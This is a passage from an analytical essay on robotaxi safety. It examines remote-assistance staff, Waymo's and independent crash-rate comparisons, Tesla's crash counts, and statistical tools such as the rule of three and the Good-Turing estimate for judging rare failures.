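### Are the remote staff drivers?

Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of the industry, disputes the claim that remote staff only advise. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person can count as a driver without an accelerator pedal, because a single input to the driving may be enough. He suggests that a Waymo could be said to drop to Level 2, where a human supervises, for the tens of seconds while it asks for help.

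Level 2 seems the wrong label when an agent answers one question and never watches the rest of the drive. But Koopman has a point about dark traffic signals, where the car waited for the agent to make a decision that a driver normally makes. If the agents are drivers, states could require them to hold American licences, and courts could hold them partly responsible for a crash. Waymo does not require its staff in the Philippines to have American licences.

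The companies reply that their systems are safe without remote help. Aurora says that if nobody answers a request, its lorry will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo also points to an audit by TÜV SÜD, whose auditors visited one of its remote centres and found that the programme followed the industry's best practice. Waymo (2025) published the result in November, and a month later the blackout overwhelmed the same programme. The audit may have been accurate about training and procedures and still have revealed little about what would happen when hundreds of cars sent the same request.

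Waymo told Markey that its cars need help materially less often per mile than they used to, but it treats the numbers as trade secrets. Motional, another developer, said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but because these figures are shares, the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. Competitors could learn something from the full figures, but so could cities that have to plan for times when cars' requests for help go unanswered. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate.

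Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Koopman told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Backup staff would help with a surge like the one in December, but an earthquake could also cut the mobile networks, and then extra staff would not help. Waymo says that a car that loses its connection can still find a place to pull over. San Francisco has asked the state to make operators write emergency plans and, where a city requests it, test them in joint exercises, some on the road. An exercise could simulate the loss of the network across a whole district while fire engines try to get through.

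## Fleet statistics and the problem of rare events

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but a fleet with such a record can still need four recalls in a year. The record comes mostly from ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly all of the cars' miles, so it is weak evidence of how they respond to a flagger, a closed lane or a stopped school bus.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

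The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself. Its Safety Impact page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the rates it gives, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 182, or 82% fewer. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures are about 58 and 3, a reduction of 95%. All these counts include crashes that other people caused.

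| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage from public records for the counties where the cars operate.
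2. They leave out freeways and keep only passenger vehicles.
3. They increase the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of them. Every 68 reported crashes become 100.
4. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

Without the third step, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The researchers cannot adjust for the time of day, because public mileage figures are annual averages. But Waymo publishes its data for others to check, and the method passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

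Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver. That driver may be drunk, distracted or in an old car, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested part of this objection over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the gap. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

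### Checks by outsiders

The insurance-funded road safety institute IIHS made its own comparison of crash rates. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

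The results varied by place and crash type. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes. The rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this is based on three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's much larger dataset is better evidence on cyclists. Teoh and colleagues made their own judgements about the crashes, but they had to rely on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

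Almost half of the Waymos in those 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's whole advantage, because airbags can go off in them too, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer than the benchmark.

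Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead of their frequency, so it doesn't require mileage data and can include every company that reports to NHTSA. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. This fits Waymo's figures, but the mix of crash types cannot show how often a company's cars crash.

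### Seventy-eight serious crashes

Reporters at Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. These happened over probably more than 100 million miles of driving.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another road user crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
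| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. Waymo made other apparent errors of caution besides the stop on US 101. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who rode into its side. Another Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and a driver hit the Waymo from behind. The collision with a child in Santa Monica was the only case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly have been partly at fault.

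The reporters worked mainly from Waymo's own crash reports. If the two accounts of the May 2026 crash in Austin describe the same event, Waymo's report did not mention that a police officer had told the car to stop. Someone who sorted that report by the same method would probably have blamed the other driver. Jang measured such omissions across companies. At least 18% of the reports that recorded an airbag deployment in a tick-box field omitted it from the narrative, and at least 7.5% of those that recorded an injury omitted the injury. In 26 crashes, the points of contact implied that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model that classified the crashes from the narratives classified only seven of them that way.

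Even so, large errors of judgement are unlikely in the 24 crashes at stop signs and lights, because being hit from behind at a red light is hard to describe in a misleading way.

### Tesla and the smaller fleets

Outsiders cannot do the same analysis for the other American operators. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo had volunteered its driverless mileage in usable form. For June 2026, EVwire lists 46 monthly crash reports from Waymo, eight from the smaller robotaxi company Avride, and two reports from Zoox that were filed on a faster schedule. These numbers mostly reflect how much each company drives.

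In February, Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's cars crashed at four to eight times the human rate, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, most of them with a human monitor in the car. However, Tesla's count includes even small scrapes, while the human rates include only collisions that people bother to report. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for people to report, as in the IIHS sample, the count falls to about three. At the lower of Fortune's two human rates, drivers would have about a 22% chance of three or more crashes in that distance. The share of Tesla's crashes that were serious enough is probably higher than in the IIHS sample, because NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, just before most of these crashes.

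More recent crash counts are still too small to settle the question. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly two million miles without a monitor up to September, or about 12 per million. For Waymo, Infobae gives 797 reported crashes in six months. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so its cars drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. If Infobae means that period, Waymo had about eight reported crashes per million miles. With only 24 crashes, Tesla's true rate could be between about 8 and 18 per million miles.

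The severity of Tesla's crashes is also in dispute. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median speed of 1 mph before impact across all 43 Tesla robotaxi reports. It also says Tesla claims no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles up to mid-October, but Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that sent someone to hospital.

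A remote human was driving in five of the 43 crashes, according to Motorhead. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged each time. In four of the five, the software had already stopped or could not continue. Those four crashes therefore began with situations the car could not handle and ended with a human error, and a crash count alone does not show either fact.

### What a crash count leaves out

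Waymo's comparison covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police data omit vehicles that were not hit. This is a reasonable way to match the two datasets, but it leaves out the pickup that fell from US 101 after traffic swerved around a stopped Waymo. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it would have missed the 2026 cases in which Waymos entered closed lanes, even if one had ended in a crash.

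The public may never learn of an entry without contact. Before Waymo filed its November recall, the California DMV and the press had described two episodes that autumn, involving four cars in total. At least seven of the eleven entries in the filing therefore appear to have been unknown to the public until then.

Fleet statistics also leave out blocked streets. After a fireworks show in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymos blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for more than three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). The fire might qualify for a crash report, but the three-hour delay would not. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down such cases.

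A good average can easily hide unusual failures, as some rough arithmetic shows. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the benchmark, so at four million miles a week, the fleet avoids about 12 a week. None of the 24 known closed-lane entries in 2026 injured anyone. If one in ten had, they would have added 2.4 injury crashes, fewer than the fleet avoids in two days.

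So the entries could be a serious defect without changing the average. They could also become much worse than the average suggests, since one car hitting a road crew at 65 mph could kill several people. A regulator can consistently accept the cars' overall record and still bar them from freeways.

### What zero events can show

Some failures have not happened yet, or not in a given city. Zero events still put a limit on how common a failure can be. If an event happens at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when

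r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

so any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities:

| | Million miles | Upper bound (3/n), per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
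| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in all three cities. By this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles and probably safer in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time, so the zero there is weak evidence that the cars are safer.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers.

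The rule assumes that the rate stays constant, that events are independent and that someone records every event. New software violates the first assumption, and Waymo's comparison pools all software versions. If only the last 10 million miles in Los Angeles came from the current version, the bound for that version would be 0.3 per million miles, twice the human rate. Older miles are still relevant when a new version changes little, but nobody outside the company can judge how much it changed. The August 2025 release changed one kind of prediction and made cars drive away from stopped school buses.

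Roads, weather and local drivers differ from city to city. Human drivers have a rate of injury crashes more than three times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix, so miles driven in Phoenix are a poor basis for a bound in Atlanta. Teoh and colleagues caution that their own results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

### How many kinds of failure are still unseen

An operator also wants to know how often the next failure will be of a kind it has never had. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives an estimate:

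chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all incidents

Suppose engineers have sorted 200 incidents into types, and 60 of the types have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 60/200, or 30%. This is because if the engineers removed one incident at random, there would be a 30% chance that the other 199 included none of the same type.

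The formula treats incidents as independent draws from a fixed mixture of types. Robotaxis often break this assumption by repeating one another's mistakes. Suppose that for 20 of the 60 one-off types, a second car had made the same mistake minutes later. The total would rise to 220 incidents, with only 40 types seen once, and the estimate would fall to 18% although the engineers had learned nothing new. Engineers should count each cluster of repeated mistakes as one incident.

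They also have to decide what counts as a type. Waymo's cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, by patrol cars and by construction vehicles. An engineer could call that one type or three, and finer categories produce more types seen only once, which raises the estimate. The formula is most useful when the same people apply the same categories over time, because a falling estimate then suggests that new types are becoming rarer. Moving to a new city or a new kind of road can raise it again, because the earlier incidents came from a different mix of situations.

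No operator publishes the list of incidents that this calculation needs.

### The long tail

A distribution has a long tail when many rare types of event together account for a large share of all events. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that edge cases determine whether autonomous vehicles are safe. If the tail is long enough, a company that fixes each case after it happens will never fix them all.

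Two hypothetical fleets each fail once per million miles. Fleet A has 10 types of failure, each occurring once in 10 million miles. Fleet B has 1,000 types, each occurring once in a billion miles. Engineers at both companies fix every type perfectly the first time it occurs.

| Miles driven | Failure rate left in fleet A | Failure rate left in fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 99% |
| 100 million | Under 0.01% | 90% |
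| 1 billion | Practically zero | 37% |

A fleet that drives four million miles a week takes almost five years to drive a billion miles. An outsider comparing crash rates on the first day could not tell the fleets apart.

A larger fleet meets rare situations more often. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would reach a fleet of Waymo's present size about twice a year, and a fleet ten times as large about every two and a half weeks. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, jokes that the first hundred robotaxis take 99% of the effort and a national fleet takes another 99%. He sees remote assistance as the "unlikely hero" for the cases that remain, provided that companies become serious about how well it works. The San Francisco power cut showed that one unusual event can cause hundreds of cars to need remote assistance at once.

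The main reply is that a driver does not need a list of rare events. People learn to drive in a few hours of lessons and then deal with things no instructor mentioned, because they already know how the world works. An expert interviewed by Tech Brew (2026) made this point about situations that involve human behaviour, and doubted that training for every case could succeed. A car that slows down for anything it cannot predict can use the same skill to handle a delivery robot, a loose sofa and an escaped horse. If the 1,000 failures in fleet B had only a few causes, a few repairs could prevent most of them.

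Waymo makes a version of this argument, saying that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle the challenges people meet in a lifetime of driving, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light. It adds that a fleet of this size meets such events regularly. The low crash rates are good evidence that the cars cope with common dangers, but much weaker evidence that they cope with rare ones, such as a police officer disappearing behind a passing lorry.

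The disagreement is about whether unusual failures share causes. An operator could test this by checking whether a repair also reduces types of failure that its engineers had never seen. The public record is mixed. The collision with the backwards pickup looks like a one-off, and Waymo has reported no similar collision since its repair. But closed lanes and stopped school buses are common on American roads, and the violations continued after a recall. Rarity is a poor excuse for those violations, because the company knew about this type of failure and had already tried to fix it.

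Human drivers also make mistakes in unusual situations, such as passing stopped school buses, driving into floodwater and misreading flaggers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads this association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting a deadly human record. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he said consistent data over millions of miles should decide the matter, not a single viral video. He is right that a single video should not decide it, but the data he was praising count crashes, and most of the failures in the videos were not crashes.

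### Counting encounters instead of miles

The most useful missing figure is the share of encounters that a car handles correctly, such as the share of flaggers it obeys. The rule of three works here too, with encounters in place of miles. If a fleet met 3,000 flaggers without an error, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 0.1%. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each met one flagger a week would reach 3,000 encounters in less than six days.

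The failure rate of human drivers would show whether a robotaxi's rate is good or bad. Suppose people wrongly pass a stopped school bus in one encounter out of 200, and robotaxis in one out of 400. Researchers would need about 9,400 encounters with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They may not need the robotaxi operators' help to study school buses, because many districts already have cameras on their buses that record passing cars. The same cameras could count both robotaxis and human drivers, including those that stopped. To study flaggers and closed lanes, researchers would need cameras at a sample of work zones.

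The term "correct response" would need a careful definition. A car that stops for a flagger and then ignores her wave has not handled the encounter well, even if nobody is in danger. Successes that depended on a remote human should be counted separately, since remote staff may not be available when many cars need help at once. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect mileage by month, place and mode of operation, and to separate remote driving from remote assistance. Those changes would make it possible to calculate fair crash rates for Tesla, Zoox and other companies, but not rates per encounter.

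The number of encounters also has to come from outside the car, because software that fails to recognise a flagger may not log the encounter. The worst failures would then be missing from both the errors and the total. Roadworks permits, police dispatch records and bus cameras do not depend on what the car's software recognises.
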